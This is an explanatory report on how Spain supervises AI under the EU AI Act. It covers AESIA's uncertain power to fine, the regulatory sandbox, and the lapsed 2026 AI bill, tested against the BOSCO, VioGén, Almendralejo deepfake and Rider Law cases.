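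These guarantees would address nearly every weakness in the statute, but the bill only requires the government to start legislating for them within six months of the law's entry into force, with no deadline for finishing. The preamble, which is not binding, describes the six months as the deadline for completing the change. The bill also leaves open whether AESIA would become an independent administrative authority like the AEPD. Until a later law settles these points, the agency's independence depends on the restraint of whoever is secretary of state.

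### Can AESIA fine anyone?

AESIA has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). AESIA's own *Información Institucional* lists inspection and punishment under the AI Act among the agency's functions.

The AI Act's chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. AESIA's statute sets out how the agency imposes penalties. One department investigates and prepares the case, the legal division assesses the file, and the director decides. A company that disagrees can go straight to the administrative courts.

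AESIA seems to lack a legal basis for imposing fines. The AI Act sets maximum amounts but leaves each country to write its own rules on penalties, unlike the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives national authorities the power to fine directly. In Spain, rules on penalties need an act of parliament. The government accepts this in the preamble to its own bill, which says that only a norm with the rank of law can define offences, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. AESIA's statute ranks lower, and it lets the agency punish only in accordance with EU rules, which leave the rules on penalties to each country.

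AESIA probably can't validly fine anyone today, and El Plural's "full power" is probably wrong. Spain has not yet set the scale of penalties or the time limits for imposing them, and any company that AESIA fined could quote the government's own preamble in its appeal. A court might still uphold a fine in a blatant case, such as a company openly selling a banned system, because the EU AI Act applies directly, takes precedence over national law, and states both what is forbidden and the highest possible fine.

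The bill would also formally designate AESIA as a market surveillance authority. The AI Act required countries to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025. For now, the agency can examine systems and propose corrections under its statute. Companies have some reason to cooperate if they expect fines later.

By December 2026, there were no publicly known fines, formal inspections or complaints involving AESIA. This is only weak evidence that the agency has been idle, because it may have handled cases privately. The bill would create a system for publishing penalties and a single window for complaints. AESIA has also had little to enforce, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

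The AEPD can already act, because data protection law applies to AI that handles personal data. In September 2026 it warned a company that was considering an AI tool to screen and assess CVs (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). Two weeks later, it announced warnings to two town councils about video surveillance projects with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). The bill would put AESIA in charge of overseeing AI in hiring, but for now a job applicant in Spain who suspects an algorithm of treating them unfairly would do better to write to the AEPD.

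### The sandbox and the guides

Spain also set up a regulatory sandbox to prepare for the AI Act. In this supervised programme, developers test a system against the legal requirements with official guidance. The government set its rules in Royal Decree 817/2023 of 8 November 2023, a month before negotiators agreed on the Act, so participants would test their systems against a draft. The secretary of state's department, not AESIA, ran the programme.

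Providers established in Spain could apply when the department opened a call. Companies and public bodies that used a provider's system could also apply, as long as the provider took part too. Applicants could enter high-risk and general-purpose systems, but not military systems or uses that the draft Act would ban. Officials chose applicants on criteria such as innovation, social benefit, transparency and product maturity, and looked for a mix of uses and company sizes.

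Participants then adapted their systems to requirements taken from the draft:

- a process for finding and managing risks;
- suitable training data;
- technical documentation;
- automatic records of what the system does;
- clear information for users;
- human oversight;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Participants assessed their own compliance, and the officials reviewed the results. Participants also had to report serious incidents and plan how they would monitor the system once it was on the market. They could withdraw, and those that finished received a record of participation, but not a licence to sell the product. The decree gave no immunity for accidents. Providers and users were liable for harm to other people if they had broken the rules or been at fault.

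Self-assessment was a realistic test because the AI Act lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance, though it may seem lenient. The choice of participants is a bigger limitation, because companies volunteered and officials picked the promising ones. The exercise can therefore show which requirements are hard to meet, but not how a careless developer would behave.

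AESIA has published 16 guides that draw on the sandbox, and they have probably helped more people than anything else it is known to have done. Two introduce the Act, thirteen explain its requirements and procedures one at a time, and the last contains checklists. The government planned for such guides when it wrote the agency's statute. They are not binding, and following them does not guarantee that a court or the European Commission will read the law the same way. Still, a small company without specialist lawyers gets a free explanation in Spanish of what it will have to do, well before the high-risk duties apply.

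The bill would repeal the sandbox decree, though this matters little because the decree reached its 36-month limit in November 2026. In its place, AESIA would set up the national sandbox that the AI Act requires. Other supervisors could open their own in the areas they oversee, but each would have to show that it had enough resources and publish a yearly report. Authorities that protect fundamental rights would take part where a sandbox touched on their work. Companies would have a better reason to join, because under the AI Act a participant that follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act during the tests.

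In September 2026, AESIA received officials from Poland and Lithuania in A Coruña to advise them on applying the AI Act, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026). The visit was part of a European project to improve the Act's implementation in Poland, Lithuania and Spain.

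## Would Spain's AI bill reach the algorithms the country has fought over?

The bill would have reached some of these algorithms, but it lapsed in October 2026, when Sánchez called an early election and parliament was dissolved. Any new government still has to write rules on penalties for the AI Act, and this bill is the most likely starting point. Four Spanish disputes are a good test of its reach. They concern a program that decides who gets an electricity discount, a police tool that rates the danger to abused women, fake nude images of schoolgirls, and the software that manages delivery riders.

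### From the 2025 draft to the 2026 bill

The cabinet approved a first draft in March 2025 and chose an urgent procedure for it (esmartcity.es, 2025). The text returned to the cabinet more than 14 months later, and the cabinet sent it to Congress on 26 May 2026.

The biggest addition was a chapter on the state's own use of AI, with an inventory of systems and an AI delegate in every state body. The AI Act requires neither. The government added them because many people asked for such measures in the public consultation, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). In two less visible changes, the bill puts AESIA in charge of AI that affects elections, a job the 2025 draft gave to the Central Electoral Board, and sets only maximum fines. The draft also had minimums, starting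 at €7.5 million for a banned practice.

### Who would supervise what

Article 5 of the bill, as published by Congreso de los Diputados, divides supervision by subject.

| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AESIA | AI in hiring and managing workers, education, public benefits and critical infrastructure; chatbots and generated content; the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or school |
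| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | AI in migration, asylum and border control; most biometric identification outside policing and the courts; the bans on collecting face images indiscriminately and on sorting people by biometric traits |
| CGPJ, the governing council of the judiciary | AI in policing and the courts; the bans on predicting crime from a person's profile alone and on most live facial recognition by police |
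| Bank of Spain and the securities regulator | Credit scoring by the firms they already supervise |
| Insurance directorate | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product regulators | AI inside regulated products such as machinery and toys |

The split keeps banks and toy makers under regulators who know them. The CGPJ is an odder choice for policing because, although it has the independence the AI Act requires, its main work is appointing, inspecting and disciplining judges. It would need technical help, which AESIA could provide by agreement.

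Few people would know which of these bodies to write to, so Article 9 makes AESIA the single place to report a suspected breach of the AI Act. Anyone could complain, and AESIA would have ten working days to pass the complaint to the right authority. That authority could inspect the system, order corrections, open penalty proceedings, or close the matter and explain why. However, complaining would not make someone a party to any penalty case that followed, so a woman who reported a faulty risk score, for example, would have no automatic right to see the file or argue her side.

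### What a breach would cost

Article 30 sets four ceilings for fines. Each is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although the lower figure can apply to small and medium-sized companies. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the percentage is higher in all four cases.

| Breach | Ceiling | Firm with €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious: selling or using a banned system | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
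| Very serious: not reporting a serious incident | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| Serious: most breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |
| Minor: lapses such as missing contact details | €500,000 or 0.5% | €10 million |

Article 99 of the AI Act allows the same €140 million fine for a banned practice, but for most other breaches by providers and deployers it allows up to 3% of turnover, which is €60 million for this firm. That is three times the bill's maximum for selling a hiring tool without the required assessment. The bill also offers a 25% reduction for admitting responsibility and another 25% for paying early. With both, the firm would pay at most €10 million for the hiring tool, or 0.5% of a year's turnover.

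The government described its bill as tougher than it is. La Moncloa's slides on the bill, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, give the maximum fine for high-risk systems as €15 million or 3%. In the bill, that ceiling applies only to unreported incidents.

Lower maximum fines make sense for a missing address but are harder to defend for an untested hiring tool, because the AI Act requires penalties that deter, and a large company might treat €10 million as a cost of doing business. An authority could also order banned systems, and those that have caused a serious incident, to be withdrawn or disconnected, which would probably worry a company more than a fine.

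The bill would not fine public bodies. Under Article 39, the authority would declare the breach, issue a warning and order whatever is needed to stop it or correct its effects. The AI Act lets each country decide whether to fine its public authorities, and Spain already exempts them from fines under data protection law. The usual justification is that a fine on a ministry only moves public money from one account to another, which is true, but a fine also embarrasses the people in charge, and a warning is easier to ignore. If a body ignored earlier orders, the authority would note this in its next decision and tighten the corrective measures. Individual officials could face disciplinary proceedings under the existing rules.

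The lack of fines matters most for the police. The bill classes live facial recognition without the required authorisation as a serious breach and an unauthorised search of recorded footage for a suspect as a minor one, but a police force would get a warning for a breach of any class.

### BOSCO and the electricity discount

BOSCO is government software that electricity companies use to check whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount for people on low incomes and some other groups. Civio, a non-profit newsroom that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, including some widowed pensioners. Civio asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and Civio sued in 2019.

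Civio lost twice, most recently in the National Court in 2024. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned that decision and ordered the state to give Civio access to the code. The judges held that when a public authority uses a program to decide on people's rights, citizens need to be able to check how it works. They also found that neither of the government's objections justified a complete refusal. They based the ruling on constitutional principles and Spain's transparency law, so it doesn't depend on the AI Act.

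That is fortunate for Civio, because BOSCO probably isn't AI in the legal sense. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. BOSCO appears to be such a program, since it compares income and family circumstances with the limits in a decree. Today's version would therefore fall outside AESIA's remit under the bill, even if it wrongly refused pensioners. If a future version used machine learning to decide on public benefits, it would be a high-risk system and AESIA would supervise it.

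The inventory in Article 12 would not have filled this gap. It covers AI systems used in the state's electronic administrative procedures, including those that are not high-risk. One paragraph refers to "each algorithm or AI system", which an official might read broadly enough to include BOSCO, but the rest of the article is about AI. The inventory would have to list each system's provider, deployer and category. The bill does not require it to include what data a system uses, how often it is wrong or how to challenge a decision, though a later decree could add such details.

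The exceptions are also wide. State bodies could leave out systems used for:

- defence, national security and critical infrastructure;
- cybersecurity;
- detecting fraud or protecting the integrity of benefits and contributions;
- any purpose where publication would run into the limits of the transparency law.

The last exception is narrower than it looks, because the Supreme Court has now shown that officials can't invoke those limits without good reason. The exception for fraud and benefits is the most worrying, because a wrongful accusation of fraud is among the worst harms such a system can cause.

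The bill goes further on tax. It would amend the General Tax Law to keep secret the algorithms that select taxpayers for inspection, where disclosure could help people evade tax. Tax inspectors do need some secrecy, but an organisation like Civio that asked for such an algorithm would face an explicit legal bar that did not exist in the BOSCO case. The inventory would also leave out the regional governments.

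### VioGén and the danger to abused women

The Interior Ministry has used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man reported for abuse will attack his partner or former partner again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the aggressor's behaviour and the woman's circumstances. The program calculates a risk level from the answers, which determines her protection, from occasional phone calls to constant surveillance. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low.

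A New York Times investigation published in July 2024 reported that police officers accepted VioGén's risk score 95% of the time. It also reported that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

Those figures are alarming, but they don't show that the program predicts badly. Most women in the system get a low score, so even a small error rate in that group produces many deaths. A fair test would compare the rate of killings at each risk level, and compare VioGén with officers working without it. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, tried to assess the program in 2022 without access to the ministry's data. It estimated that only one in seven women who sought police protection in 2021 got it, and many of the 31 women it interviewed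 described problems with the questionnaire. Their accounts can show how the process goes wrong, but 31 interviews are too few to measure how often it does.

Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who works for the ministry and helped create VioGén, defended it to the New York Times by saying there would be more killings without it. He may well be right, since a standard questionnaire at least makes every officer ask about weapons and threats. The ministry introduced a new version in January 2025.

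Legally, VioGén fits the AI Act better than BOSCO does. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Whether VioGén counts as AI is still arguable, because its developers used fairly simple statistics. If it does, the CGPJ would supervise it under the bill and could demand its documentation, test it and order changes. That would be an improvement on an outside audit, but it could take years, because the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave systems already used by public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

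### The fake nudes in Almendralejo

In September 2023, families in Almendralejo, a town in Extremadura, discovered that schoolboys had used an app to turn ordinary photos of girls into realistic nudes and shared them on messaging apps. More than 20 girls were affected, the youngest aged 11. In 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz sentenced 15 boys to a year's probation for creating and spreading child abuse images and for offences against the girls' moral integrity. The boys also had to attend classes on equality and responsible use of technology. Boys under 14 could not be prosecuted.

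In November 2025, Spanish newspapers reported that the AEPD had imposed a €2,000 fine for sharing one of the images, reduced to €1,200 for admitting responsibility and paying early.

Existing law therefore dealt with the boys but not with the company that sold them the tool. The EU's new ban on selling or using AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes is meant to address that gap. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service credited the country with proposing the ban, with French support, after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, created nude images of women and children. The ban would still not apply to a schoolboy, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

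Under the bill, AESIA would enforce the new ban by default until the cabinet named another authority. But Article 14 lists the punishable practices by their letters in the AI Act, from a to h, which cover only the eight original bans. Spanish law requires offences to be defined in advance, so AESIA probably could not have fined the maker of a nudity app under that article. Congress could have fixed this with a one-line amendment. The omission is still strange, because the cabinet approved the bill less than three weeks after the EU had agreed on the ban, and advertised both in the same press release. Even with the amendment, collecting a fine from an anonymous company outside the EU would be difficult, and blocking the app would probably help more.

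### The Rider Law

Law 12/2021, known as the Rider Law, presumes that delivery riders who work through an app are employees. It also gives worker representatives in every company, not only delivery platforms, the right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect hiring, dismissal or working conditions. It does not entitle them to the source code.

There is little public evidence of how often representatives use this right. The best-known example is Just Eat, which signed an agreement with Spain's two largest unions in December 2021 that included information about its algorithm and a joint committee to discuss it. Glovo, the largest Spanish delivery platform, kept treating most of its riders as self-employed and announced only in December 2024 that it would hire them. Riders who weren't recognised as employees had no representatives to request the information.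 Using the right also takes some expertise, because a list of parameters means little to a works council that can't tell which ones matter.

Since 5 October 2026, individual workers have had the right to a written explanation from their company of the algorithms involved in decisions about their jobs, according to *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (González Senosiain, 2026). This could be more useful than the Rider Law in small companies where workers have no representatives.

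Under the bill, AESIA would join the labour inspectorate in supervising high-risk AI at work. It could punish an employer that let an untrained person oversee a hiring algorithm, or failed to tell people that such a system was helping to make decisions about them. But the bill's list of offences omits the AI Act's requirement that employers inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, a duty that closely resembles the Rider Law. If an employer ignored that duty, a union would have to rely on labour law. The AI Act's workplace protections are also among those the EU has delayed, as de la Serna (2026) noted in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*.

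### What happened to the bill

In August 2026 the bill was still with the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation, according to a dossier by Congreso de los Diputados. Sánchez called the election on 5 October, and the dissolution of parliament ended work on more than 300 proposed laws, including 89 government bills. Each can return only if someone reintroduces it and it goes through the whole procedure, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). González Senosiain confirmed that the AI bill was among those that lapsed, and noted that Sánchez mentioned AI in only one sentence of the speech announcing the election.

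The conservative People's Party (PP) won the general election on 29 November and has an absolute majority together with Vox, a party further to the right, according to Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026). The right took 186 of the 350 seats, according to El Español's *Resultados Elecciones generales 2026 en España, ganador en directo* (2026). Sánchez's government stays on as a caretaker until Congress elects a prime minister. A caretaker government can't send bills to parliament, so the AI bill is unlikely to return before 2027.

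It is unclear what the PP and Vox would do about AI supervision. The PP has been willing to legislate on AI in Galicia, where it runs the regional government. A 2025 Galician law promotes the technology and governs its use by the regional administration. AESIA's location in A Coruña gives the party's Galician branch a reason to keep the agency. Vox campaigns against EU regulation in general, and the PP may need its votes.

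Any Spanish government will still have to name supervisors and set penalties. According to the dossier by the Congreso de los Diputados, Germany passed its law in July 2026, while France and Ireland were still working on theirs that summer. A new Spanish government could meet its EU obligations with a much shorter law. The inventory and the AI delegates would be the easiest parts to drop, since they came from Spain's own consultation and no EU law requires them.
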